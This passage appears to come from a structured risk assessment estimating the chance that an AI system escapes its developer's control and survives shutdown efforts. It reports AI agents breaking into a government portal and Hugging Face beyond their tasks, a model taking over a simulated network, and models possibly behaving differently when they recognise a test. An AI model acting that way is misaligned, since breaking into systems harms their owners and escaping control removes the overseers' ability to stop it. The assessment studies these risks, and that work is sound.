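> **Evidence.** OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026 and into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI took about 50 days to notice the first case and a week to trace the second to its agents. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview took over an undefended simulated network in six of ten runs. The assessors know of no system that has survived for 14 days against its developer's efforts.
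>
> **Another explanation.** The agents may have taken advantage of weak security while carrying out their tasks. If so, these cases show that agents can get out, but not that they would resist a shutdown.
>
> **Gaps.** The assessors don't know what undisclosed models can do, how differently models behave when they recognise a test, or how long an escaped system could keep finding computers to run on. The estimate for the last step, from a surviving system to deaths, rests on assumptions alone.
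>
> **Probability range.** The probability for the whole period is between 0.01% and 1%, with a central estimate of 0.1%. Nearly all of this range comes from uncertainty about the last step.
>
> **Confidence.** Confidence is low because developers supplied much of the information, models change within months, and nobody has observed the later steps.
>
> **Indicators.** The estimate should rise if a system outside a test keeps running for 24 hours after its developer tries to stop it, or if a model takes over a defended test network in at least 20 of 40 runs. It should fall if developers show in unannounced drills that they can find and stop every copy of a system within a day.
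>
> **Next review.** The next review is due on 1 March 2027, or within seven days of any indicator being met.
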